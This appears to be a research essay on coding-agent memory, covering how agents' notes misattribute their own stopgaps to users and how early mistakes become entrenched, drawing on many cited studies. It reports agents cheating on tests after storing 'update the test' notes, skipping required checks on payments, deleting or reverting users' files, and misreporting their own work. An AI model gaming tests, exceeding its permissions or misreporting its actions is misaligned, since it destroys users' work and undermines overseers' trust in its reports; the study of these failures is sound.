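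*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes how an agent checks a saved fact about a repository. Each fact includes a reason and links to the lines of code that support it. The agent opens those lines before relying on the fact, corrects it if the code contradicts it, and is encouraged to save it again if the code matches. GitHub planted false facts that contradicted the code, and the agents caught them in every test case.

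The line about the timeout would pass this check, because the same agent wrote both the line and the code. Saving the fact again would also renew its date. Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, so a stopgap that agents keep confirming could stay indefinitely.

### From an action to a preference

Notes that are rewritten several times can stop showing where their contents came from, as can summaries that are compacted repeatedly. At the end of the first session, the agent could write "raised timeout to 60 s, test passes", which still describes something the agent did.

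Later an agent tidies the notes. Claude Code, for instance, prompts Claude to shorten the memory index when it nears its size limit, and an entry about last month's test is an obvious one to trim. The entry becomes "checkout uses a 60 s timeout", which makes a temporary change look like a permanent feature of the project.

In a third session, an agent raises the timeout on the stock database and notices the line about checkout. It takes the two long timeouts for a pattern and writes "the user prefers long timeouts".

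| Note | What the rewriting removed | What a later agent will probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "raised timeout to 60 s, test passes" | The old value, the doubt, the temporary status | An agent changed a number to fix a test |
| "checkout uses a 60 s timeout" | The author and the reason | The project needs 60 seconds |
| "the user prefers long timeouts" | The number and the place | The user would want a long timeout elsewhere too |

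Only the last note is false, and it is also the hardest to check. An agent can compare "60 s" with the code, but nothing in the code would show that the user doesn't prefer long timeouts. Each rewrite was reasonable by itself, since memory is for information that will be useful later, and a general preference applies to more tasks than an old event does.

Memory files mix statements that an agent should treat differently. "The user said that customers must never wait more than ten seconds" reports the user's words. It may go out of date, but the agent should follow it until the user changes it. "The user seems to prefer long timeouts" is an inference that may have been wrong from the start, and its reliability depends on the observations behind it. "The agent raised the timeout to 60 seconds" records an action. It remains true whatever the user wants, but it doesn't instruct the agent to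 do anything.

*HabitusMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for personal assistants, similarly criticizes existing systems for storing claims without the evidence for them. A habit the user has confirmed many times then looks the same as something the agent noticed once. A gift chosen for a friend, the paper's example, reveals little about the user's own taste, and a timeout the agent chose itself reveals even less about the user's preferences.

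### How agents' notes stretch what happened

In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues gave five Claude models small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. One read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The researchers rated 599 notes on a five-level scale of how much they permitted. Of these, 93.0% were broader than what the user had said, by about two levels on average. In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here", and only 32 of 575 notes tied this to the current task.

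The notes made agents more likely to act without necessary checks. In simulated high-stakes tasks, such as sending a large payment run to an unverified account, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never acted without the necessary check when they had no memory. With the notes, Sonnet acted without it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%. With the raw conversation instead of the note, the rates for the two models were between 10% and 60%. Rewriting the conversation as a note usually raised the rate, though on tasks with a batch of items the conversation could do as much harm.

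These notes went beyond something the user had actually said. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, the notes came from the agent's own repairs. The code was correct and locked but had an outdated test, so the right repair was to update the test, although nobody told the agent to. Agents often recorded a procedure such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then gave agents the notes for a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of tasks without the notes and 74% with them, while Fable 5's rate barely changed.

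This is the closest measured parallel to the checkout notes, because a record of what an agent did once became a rule for what agents should do. It is not misattribution, though, since the notes did not have to present the rule as the user's. Liang and colleagues chose later tasks that the notes did not fit, so the percentages do not measure how often such notes cause trouble in ordinary work. A note's breadth did not reliably predict how often agents acted unsafely, so reading the notes may not be enough to find the dangerous ones.

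*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants confuse their own proposals with the user's decisions. Its evidence about coding agents is indirect because it tested personal assistants, mostly on small, fast models. In one scenario, the assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one version and moves on without answering in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

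Across four memory systems and four models, the assistants got both versions right in at most 23% of pairs. An assistant that always asks would also fail every pair, so Chen and colleagues separately counted how often assistants carried out a proposal the user had ignored. Qwen3.8-Flash with the memory system Mem0 did so 26% of the time. This rose to 53% when the researchers added the text of the proposals to its input without the user's response. An accurate record of the agent's suggestions can therefore do harm if it omits the user's answers.

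Even with access to the full conversation, including the user's answer or lack of one, Qwen3.8-Flash got only 14% of the pairs right. It was the best of the four models on this test.

### What happens to the source when an entry changes

Notes also change when new information arrives. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, compared how memory systems handle this and whether the source of an entry survives. Part of their comparison is as follows:

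| Memory system | What an update does | What remains of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Overwrites or deletes the old entry | Nothing about the old entry |
| Memobase | Overwrites the old value | Nothing, because it deletes the original messages |
| Mastra | Rewrites its whole log when the log gets too long | Nothing after the rewrite |
| Hindsight | Merges entries, and the newest wins | A link from each fact to its source |
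| Zep | Marks the old entry as no longer valid | A link to the original conversation |
| ByteRover | Makes a logged edit with a reason | A record for each entry |
| Agent Zero Memory | Adds a new entry and keeps the old one | A link to the original material |

Suppose the user once said that checkout must time out after ten seconds, and an agent later saves its own stopgap, "checkout uses a 60 s timeout". A system that overwrites old entries replaces the user's instruction and keeps no record of it. Zep keeps the instruction but may mark it as out of date. Preserving the history does not settle which entry should count, and a rule that the newest entry wins often favours the agent, because the agent is often the last to write.

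Zhu and Wu work at Zero Labs, which built Agent Zero Memory, and their comparison favours that system. They compared how the systems work but did not test whether information about sources is preserved in practice. Agent Zero Memory scored 95.60% and 93.60% on two benchmarks, but these test how well it recalls long conversations, not whether it knows who made a decision. The system labels each item with one of five origins, but one of these, "dialogue", covers both the user and the agent. An agent would have to follow the link to the original message to learn which of them wrote it.

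The comparison also leaves out the built-in memories of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot. It is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as a guide to which coding agent to trust.

### Whether the notes are worth having

Without notes, users have to repeat their instructions in every new session, such as asking the agent to pause for review between phases. Anthropic advises putting instructions given only in conversation into CLAUDE.md. These instructions are the strongest case for notes, because the user made the decision and wants it to last.

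GitHub reports the most favourable figures for agent memory. In its trial, real developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it did not. But GitHub was testing its own product, and a merge is weak evidence about any single choice in the code.

Independent tests of instruction files show less benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) ran four coding agents on real software issues. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the success rate and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both kinds made the agents take more steps and cost more. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on real pull requests and also found no effect on success. It concluded that the agents failed because they lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. It cites another study in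 which AGENTS.md files shortened the agents' running time, so the evidence on efficiency is mixed.

These tests measured whether an agent could finish a single task, so they would miss the benefit of not having to explain the same thing repeatedly. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* also found that agents generally follow the instructions in such files. A false requirement in an instruction file will probably affect the work even if the file as a whole doesn't improve the success rate.

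When an inferred preference is relevant, the agent can rely on it or ask the user. Let p be the probability that the note is right, q the cost of asking, and c the cost of acting on a wrong note. Relying on the note is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c < q, which means p > 1 − q/c

Suppose a question takes 20 seconds of the user's time. If a wrong guess about indentation takes a minute to correct, the agent should rely on the note when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. If work built around a wrong timeout takes half an hour to undo, the note has to be more than 98.9% likely to be right. These times are invented, but few inferred preferences could meet the second standard. Inferred preferences are therefore most useful for small matters that come up often. For a setting like the timeout, the agent should ask once and save both the question and the answer.

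### A handoff note for the checkout session

Soldani recommends that a handoff note include the objective, the work completed, the decisions the user approved, the open issues, exact file references, the checks already done and the next safe step. It should leave out conversation that doesn't affect the task. For the checkout session, such a note might read:

> The user asked the agent to make the failing checkout test pass, and the test now passes. Nobody has tried checkout with the payment service down. The payment service took longer than 5 seconds to respond, so the agent raised the checkout timeout from 5 to 60 seconds and added a retry wrapper around the payment call. The agent did not discuss either change with the user, who has made no decisions about timeouts. The 60-second value is a guess that got the test through. Both changes can be removed once the payment service is faster.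 The agent also wrote `seed_orders.py` to create test orders and left it in the project. The next step is to ask the user how long a customer should wait.

A real note would also give the path of each changed file. It is easy to forget to write "User's decisions about timeouts: none", because the line records something that didn't happen, but it would have stopped the agent in the second session from calling 60 seconds the user's setting.

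Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a line would help some models but not others. When they told the models whether the user had accepted each proposal, the share of pairs correct rose from 9% to 34% for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 7% to 41% for DeepSeek-Flash, but stayed near zero for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Soldani also warns that a handoff "is not evidence". The next agent has only the previous agent's account of what it checked, so it should reopen the code and rerun the test. To confirm that the user made no decision about timeouts, it would need to read the user's messages or ask the user.

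Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* recommends persistent memory for lasting information, not for a task's temporary status. In the checkout example, the agent instead put a stopgap in the notes that every session loads. The handoff note belongs in a separate file that someone deletes when the work is finished. If the user then answers "ten seconds at most", that answer is worth keeping in the permanent notes, in the user's own words and with the date.

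The agent should write the timeout entry when it makes the change, because by the end of a long session it may have only a summary that omits the reason for the 60 seconds.

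## Scripts and settings whose author is unknown

If nobody recorded who chose a 60-second timeout, a coding agent in a new session has to look for evidence in the project. Anyone can directly check what Git stores and what instructions companies publish for their agents. The experiments provide less direct evidence, because none of them had an agent return to work it had forgotten.

### What Git and the file system record

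Git records an author only when someone makes a commit. Before that, it can show that a line in the checkout code has changed from 5 to 60 since the last commit, but not who changed it. It shows even less about seed_orders.py, which is untracked, meaning that Git doesn't store versions of it, so there is no earlier version to compare it with.

The operating system records a date and an owner account for each file. But Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that agents run with the user's own access rights, so a script the agent made will normally have the same owner as one the user made.

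Agents' instructions can widen these gaps. One Codex prompt, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md*, tells the agent not to commit its changes or add comments inside the code unless the user asks. Both rules leave the user in control of the project, but the agent could have explained the 60 seconds in a commit message or a comment.

Git normally takes a commit's author name from the settings on the user's computer, so an agent's commit can appear under the user's name. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a comparison of Claude Code's instructions before and after a major release, lists a rule that Claude must check a commit's authorship before amending (rewriting) it. If the commit came from an earlier Claude session and has no co-author line, Claude will probably find the user's name.

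An agent can trace a single line with git blame, which shows the last commit to change each line of a file, with a name and a date. It doesn't show the reason for the change, so the agent has to open the commit and read the message, which may say only "fix checkout test". If a linter, a program that checks and tidies code, has since re-indented the line, git blame shows the linter's change instead, and the change from 5 to 60 is further back in the history.

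| State of the artifact | What Git shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Script never added to Git | Its name in a list of untracked files | Who made it, and why |
| Timeout changed but not committed | The old and new values | Who changed it, and why |
| Timeout committed by the agent under the user's name | The user's name, a date and a message | Whether the user chose the value |
| Timeout line later re-indented | The commit that tidied it | Who set the value, unless the agent searches further back |

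Zhong and colleagues add that Git does not track files outside the project or files the user has set it to ignore, and the ignored files often hold sensitive information. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite.

### Rules that credit the user

The recommended prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* assumes that the user made any changes the agent did not. It warns the agent that the project may contain uncommitted changes. The agent must never revert existing changes it did not make, unless the user asks, "since these changes were made by the user". OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* has the same sentence, as does a copy of a Codex prompt on Tech Dev Notes. The ban on reverting goes back at least to a guide from September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Prompts for other models may be worded differently.

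Users' complaints show why such a rule exists. In the forum thread *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user reports that Codex reverted files the user had changed while it was working, and called this "clean up". In *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, a Cursor user complains that the agent mistook manual edits for unintended changes and tried to revert them. The user who posted *Codex overwrote months of my local project work* had no backup, and Git's recovery tools found nothing useful.

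These are single accounts, but Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover what was lost, 40% involved some permanent loss. The researchers searched for reports of misuse, so these figures don't show how often agents misuse files.

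The rule protects the user's work, but it allows for only two authors, the agent and the user. An agent in a new session has no record of its earlier edits, so its own uncommitted changes look like someone else's. Under the rule, it would then attribute the 60-second timeout to the user. The prompt also tells the agent to work with such changes when they are in files it has touched recently. The agent did something similar in the second checkout session, when it built its new check around the old timeout.

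The ban is sensible, but the reason OpenAI gives for it causes trouble. A rule like "do not revert changes whose origin you don't know" would protect the same files without telling the agent that the user made the changes. It would also be accurate when the changes came from colleagues, linters or other agents.

If Codex notices unexpected changes while working, the same prompt requires it to stop immediately and ask. A change left over from earlier work might count as unexpected, but the prompt already attributes existing changes to the user, so the agent has little reason to ask about it.

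*Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You* describes a narrower notice in Claude Code. When a user or a linter edits a file during a session and there is no room to show the change, the harness tells Claude that the file changed and to reread it if it needs the current content. As described, the notice does not tell Claude to keep the edit. It covers linter edits as well as user edits, though a linter's edit reveals little about what the user wants.

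An agent can treat a file it is still writing as someone else's. Monperrus, who built a tool for people and agents to edit files together, describes a bug in the code editor Antigravity. The editor sometimes autosaves a new file while it is still empty. The agent then finds that the file "already exists" and skips the rest of its write, so the text is lost.

### How agents treat code that a user changed

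*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a user edits the code during a task. The researchers took 200 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and used earlier runs by three models to find the lines that a repair was likely to involve. A separate agent, which could see the correct repair, then wrote a change to the same area that reflected a plausible misunderstanding. These changes averaged seven lines. The researchers ran tests to confirm that each change did not fix the issue and was incompatible with the correct repair.

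When the agent under test reached those lines, the harness inserted the change and sent a message in which a simulated user claimed to have made it. The harness tried this up to three times in each run. If the agent had removed the change, the harness could put it back, and the messages grew firmer until the user told the agent to stop reverting their work.

All nine models solved fewer issues under these conditions, by 7.7 percentage points on average. The table shows six of the nine, along with how often each agent removed or revised the user's change in the runs it went on to fail:

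| Model | Issues solved alone | Issues solved with conflicting edits | Failed runs in which the agent revised the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 52.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 49.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 18.0% |

The last column covers only runs in which the agent failed to solve an issue it had solved without the edits. There were 526 such runs across all nine models, and in 63.3% of them the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced the code with a different mistake, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of the problem. Language models assigned these labels, and two independent judgements agreed on 93.9% of the runs.

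Models that challenged the edit more often tended to lose less, but a model could challenge it and still fail. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom kept the conflicting code, but in 37.9% of its failures it replaced that code with a wrong fix.

The loss seems to come from the conflict rather than the interruption. Seven models lost an average of 7.2 points with conflicting edits, but their average changed by only 0.1 points when the inserted change was a helpful step towards the repair. The comparison isn't exact, because the harness inserted the helpful change once and the conflicting one up to three times.

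Tan and colleagues also tried 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks with longer tasks. The average loss was 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, but they lost 10 and 8 points on DeepSWE.

Some of these failures may be obedience, because the simulated user insists that the agent leave the code alone, and an agent that complies fails the tests. With a real user, the agent would often be right to point out the conflict and ask, but doing so earns no credit on the benchmark.

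The condition most like a forgotten stopgap had no message, so the agent had to notice the bad code itself. The four models tested lost between 1.0 and 9.5 points. Each result comes from a single run, and sending a message without an edit changed scores by between −2.0 and +3.0 points, so the smaller losses may be noise. MiniMax M2.7's loss of 9.5 points is harder to attribute to noise, and suggests that some models fail to correct bad code even when nobody has claimed it. Telling the agent that the edit was the user's slightly lowered three of the four models' scores, but the differences are too small to show that the claim mattered.

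An agent has some reason to assume that an unfamiliar change is the user's. In SWE-chat, Tan and colleagues found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of sessions. But that figure counts sessions, so it doesn't give the probability that any particular change came from the user, let alone a change left over from an earlier session.

### Keep, change or ask

As with an inferred preference in the notes, an agent that finds the 60 seconds can rely on it or ask the user, but it can also change the value. Let p be the probability that the user wants the setting, and suppose, with invented costs, that overwriting a wanted setting costs 20, building on an unwanted one costs 30, and asking costs 5. The expected costs are:

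- Keep: 30 × (1 − p)
- Change: 20 × p
- Ask: 5

Asking has a lower expected loss than changing when 20p > 5, which means p is above 0.25. It has a lower expected loss than keeping when 30(1 − p) > 5, which means p is below about 0.83. The agent should therefore ask when p is between those two values.

The earlier Bayes example gives three values of p, depending on who wrote the 60 seconds:

| Who wrote the 60 seconds | p | Cost of keeping | Cost of changing | Cheapest choice |
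|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.87 | 3.9 | 17.4 | Keep |
| Unknown | 0.50 | 15 | 10 | Ask |
| The agent, as a guess | 0.30 | 21 | 6 | Ask |

If the agent guessed the value and later mistakes it for the user's choice, it keeps the setting and expects a loss of 3.9. The true expected loss is 21, more than four times the loss from asking. The mistake is also hard for the agent to catch, because at a confidence of 0.87 it sees no reason to ask.

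The result depends on how easily the user can answer. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco found an instruction in Claude Code telling the model that "the user is not watching in real time". The harness adds it only in some configurations, but it added it on Milco's machine even though he had manual mode on. If the user really is away and the penalty for asking is above 12, asking is never the best choice. The agent should then keep the setting if p is above 0.6, change it if p is below 0.6, and report what it did either way.

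OpenAI's recommended prompt also discourages questions by telling Codex to make reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked". An agent that has found a workable timeout isn't blocked. OpenAI notes beside the prompt that more clarification may be desirable in actual use.

### Files that Git can't restore

An agent needs to be much more certain before deleting an untracked file than before changing a timeout. For example, an agent may be deciding whether to delete seed_orders.py. If the user relies on the script or has added test data to it, deleting it may destroy the only copy. We can rate that harm at 500 and the harm of leaving an unwanted script in the project at 1.

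Deleting the script does less expected harm than leaving it only if 500p < 1 − p, which means p is below about 0.002. The agent therefore has to be at least 99.8% certain that the user doesn't want the script. With the timeout, 75% certainty was enough to change the value without asking.

If the script were in Git, having to restore it might count as a loss of only 2. Deleting it would then have a lower expected loss than leaving it when 2p < 1 − p, so the agent would need to be only two-thirds certain. The required certainty is lower almost entirely because someone could get the file back.

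Asking about the script is more trouble than the clutter, so the agent should usually leave it alone and mention it in the closing message. If the script is in the way of the task, the agent can move it somewhere safe. Even if the agent recognises the script as its own work, it can't assume the script is safe to delete, since the user may have been running it every day.

### Checking before asking

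One objection is that agents already ask for approval too often. In 80 of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied, users had let the agent run without approvals, and they argue that constant prompts push people to do this. Another 31 reports involved prompts with too little information for users to judge, such as a request to run a setup script whose contents they couldn't see.

But most of those prompts are requests for permission to run a command. A question about what the user wants, such as "Do you need checkout to wait 60 seconds?", is easier to answer than a request to approve a command the user may not understand. Still, a question wastes the user's time if the agent could have found the answer in the records.

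The agent can start with git blame and the commit it names, then look at the uncommitted changes. If the harness still has the old transcript, searching it for the edit from 5 to 60 will show whether the agent made the change and what the user had asked for. If the transcript also shows that the user explicitly approved the change, the agent may not need to ask.

In the Bayes example, there was a 65% chance that the agent had set the 60-second timeout of unknown origin and a 35% chance that the user had. If the records always identified the author, the agent would learn in about a third of cases that the user typed the value, and could keep it without asking. In the rest, it would still ask, but it could ask a better question: "I raised this from 5 to 60 seconds to get a test through. May I lower it?"

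A new request can make it unnecessary to find out who wrote a value. Suppose the user wants checkout to fail fast, and this lowers p to 0.10 before the agent considers who wrote the timeout. If the transcript then shows that the agent guessed the value, p stays at 0.10. The expected loss from changing the timeout is only 2, so the agent can lower it and mention the change afterwards.

Finding the timeout edit in a transcript is strong evidence that the agent made it. Failing to find it proves little, because the harness may have deleted the transcript or another agent may have made the edit.

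### Making changes reversible

A different approach is to make mistakes less harmful. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. They call this staging. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot by itself, but only the user can make the changes final.

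The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects of 10 to 41 lines, each with a routine command that did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one case, a formatting command had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents. Claude returned to the previous snapshot, read the script behind the command and concluded that it was destructive.

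In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them as normal. A deployment command deleted the source folder after copying it, an installer replaced two settings files with standard values, and a repair tool reset two more. YoloFS kept all these changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether real users would. In two of the cases, the agent accepted altered settings because they looked reasonable, and an old 60-second timeout can escape notice for the same reason.

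On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user less often with YoloFS (0.4 times per task) than without it (0.9 times). It succeeded in 99% of tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, so results may differ for longer jobs.

In the checkout example, YoloFS would have shown the user the new timeout, the retry wrapper and seed_orders.py before any of them reached the real project. The agent had raised the timeout on purpose, so it probably would not have undone that change, and the user would have had to notice the 60 in the final review.

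## How an early mistake becomes settled practice

If the user misses the timeout of 60 in a final review, it stays in the project and later sessions build on it. In this process, called entrenchment, an early mistake becomes harder to remove because later work relies on it. The evidence for entrenchment is indirect because researchers have studied parts of the process, mostly in related tasks, but have not followed one misattributed workaround from start to finish.

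### Four steps in the checkout project

A mistake starts to become entrenched when an agent treats an earlier workaround as the user's decision, as happened in the second checkout session. The mistake was still easy to fix at that point. A note saying that the number was a guess, or a question to the user, would have kept it from becoming settled practice.

New code then relies on the workaround. Suppose the user wants the shop to release reserved stock when a customer doesn't finish paying. The retry wrapper tries the payment twice, so an agent works out that a payment can take 120 seconds and writes a job that holds the stock for 130. The code around the timeout doesn't mention this job. The agent could have stopped the mistake from spreading by checking who set the 60-second timeout before relying on it. It could at least have made the job calculate the holding time from the timeout, so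 that changing the timeout would also change the holding time.

In the third step, the agent writes tests and notes that treat the workaround as correct. It adds a test that fails unless the timeout is 60 seconds, and expands the note to "checkout requires a 60 s timeout; stock holds depend on it". The test records only what the code did when the test was written, but the next agent to try 10 seconds will see a failure and may conclude that 10 is wrong. A test based on something the user had said, such as how long a customer may wait, would not fail just because the timeout was no longer 60.

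In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents almost always ran an outdated test command from an instruction file, and followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. They never used an outdated code location, apparently because the task didn't lead them to it. When the researchers deleted the line with the test command, agents used its old path in only 1 of 80 runs. Agents usually recovered from the bad command and finished the job, but they said where they got the path in only 2 of 133 runs. As a result, the person who could correct the file rarely learned that it was wrong.

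Finally, removing the workaround looks to the agent like disobeying the user. The user asks for the payment page to give up after 10 seconds. The agent finds the setting, the stock job, the test and the note, which seem to confirm one another, though all four come from a single guess. If a summary has also dropped the user's ban on long timeouts, nothing in the agent's input contradicts them. The agent replies that the request conflicts with the user's own requirement and offers a progress bar instead. It could still correct the mistake by looking for a message in which the user asked for 60 seconds, or by telling the user what depends on the number and asking whether to change it all. But the user may believe the agent and reply "fine, leave it". The user has then approved the timeout, but on the basis of a false account of where it came from.

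### When keeping the mistake is the cheapest choice

An agent may leave the timeout alone even if it knows that the number was a guess. The invented costs used earlier were 20 for overwriting a wanted setting, 30 for building on an unwanted one and 5 for asking, with a probability p of 0.30 that the user wants 60 seconds. Let r be the cost of reworking everything that depends on the timeout. An agent that asks has to do this work only if the user doesn't want the setting, so the expected costs are:

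- Keep: 30 × (1 − p) = 21
- Change: 20 × p + r = 6 + r
- Ask: 5 + (1 − p) × r = 5 + 0.7r

When r is close to 0, asking is still the best option, but once r passes about 23, keeping the timeout is better. If the stock job, the test and the notes have raised r to 25, asking carries a loss of 22.5 and keeping the timeout a loss of 21.

This calculation covers a single session. An unwanted timeout keeps costing the shop money for as long as it stays, so if later losses were counted, asking the user would remain worthwhile for longer. An agent that considers only today's task will leave the timeout in place and may add more code that depends on it.

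### What real sessions show about persistence

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most came from chat histories that developers had published with a tool called SpecStory, and the rest from an early version of SWE-chat. The researchers looked for misalignment, defined as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed each episode of misalignment with supporting quotations. A second pass removed those that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

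A session contained a misalignment in 51.9% of cases when the previous session in the same repository had one, and in 33.6% when it did not. When adjacent sessions both had a misalignment, faulty code also recurred 1.6 times as often as chance would predict, and malformed commands recurred about four times as often as chance would predict.

This pattern fits entrenchment, but differences in project difficulty could also produce it. Suppose that half of all sessions come from hard projects, where 60% of sessions have a misalignment, and half from easy ones, where 20% do, and that no session affects the next. A session with a misalignment then probably comes from a hard project, and the next session in that project has a 50% chance of a misalignment. After a session without one, the chance is 33%. These invented rates give results close to the real figures without any entrenchment. Differences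 between users could have the same effect, since someone who complains readily will have more recorded misalignments in every session.

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user pushed back, in 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself unprompted. The last figure probably understates self-correction, because mistakes that an agent fixes before the user objects usually don't appear in the data. The self-correction rate was 20.21% for malformed commands and tool calls, which tend to produce an error message at once, whereas a 60-second timeout setting produces none.

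The study has no category for misattribution. The most common symptoms it recorded were breaking an explicit constraint (38.33% of episodes), misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) and misreporting the agent's own work (22.58%), and a misattributed timeout could fall under any of them. The study also misses errors that nobody noticed or that developers fixed by hand without mentioning them. These probably include many misattributions, because a user who has forgotten the timeout, or never knew about it, has no reason to object when an agent says they chose it.

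### How models repeat what is in front of them

Experiments can remove the influence of hard projects and particular users. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then checked whether the model added correctly at turn 100, whatever total it started from.

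The models' accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better when those histories were correct, but errors still reduced the accuracy of even models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier code in the same way, because its task is often to change that code. *Contextual Drag* (2026) also found that when reasoning models had a wrong solution in their input, their new attempts tended to contain structurally similar errors, even when the input indicated that the solution was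 wrong.

Stored experience can have a similar effect across sessions. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that look up similar past tasks and use them as examples. The closer a stored task was to the current one, the more closely the agent's output tended to match the stored output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent often repeated the error, and saving the new result added another bad example for later tasks.

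The researchers compared four rules for what to store, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right:

| What the agent adds to its memory | Writing code to query health records | Planning a car's path | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every result | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Results a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
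| Results that pass a check against the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was tiny on the network attack task. The strict check did best on all three tasks. With that check in place, deleting stored records that had repeatedly led to poor results further raised accuracy on the health records task, to 42.65%.

A software project has no known correct answer for what the user wants. Its tests can show that checkout works, and they pass with the workaround of a 60-second timeout. A rule that stores only successful work would therefore store that workaround too.

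*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that only affects an agent's later behaviour from one that also shapes a new memory entry. In the checkout project, the error affects the agent's behaviour when it builds the stock job around the 60-second timeout. If the agent then writes "the user prefers long timeouts" to memory, correcting the timeout will not remove that entry.

### Agents that build on their own code

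*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems whose requirements grow over three to eight rounds. In each round, the agent received the new requirements and its own earlier code but not the earlier conversation, much like an agent in a new checkout session. No model completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of rounds. The scores were low partly because each round repeats the earlier tests, so a mistake in the second round can make the agent fail every later one.

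The structure of the code also got worse. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was in functions that were already complicated, compared with 53% of the 473 human-written projects the researchers examined. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds, with nearly identical code for each of seven options. Telling models to avoid bloated code improved their initial code but usually didn't stop it from getting worse.

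A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes the same habit, saying that an agent may avoid changing the existing structure "even when it wrote that structure itself". *SWE-Milestone* (2026) found that agents spent more effort on rework and error recovery as they built later parts of a project on their earlier work.

A more careful comparison, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that agents' code is not simply a bad foundation. The study used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects, and tested five coding systems with two models each. Agents attempted each later task twice in fresh sessions, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The task, model and tests were the same, so the difference between the two attempts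 measured the effect of the inherited code.

Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code instead of the developers' code. The gap was 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. In one project, Claude Code's first change split the input incorrectly. The agent reused the faulty logic in its second change and failed a task it had solved when starting from the developers' code.

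Most of the drop in performance came from old failures. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed an earlier test before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. But agents could not see these tests, so nobody had told them that anything was broken. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code, and their 2.7-point lead could easily be chance.

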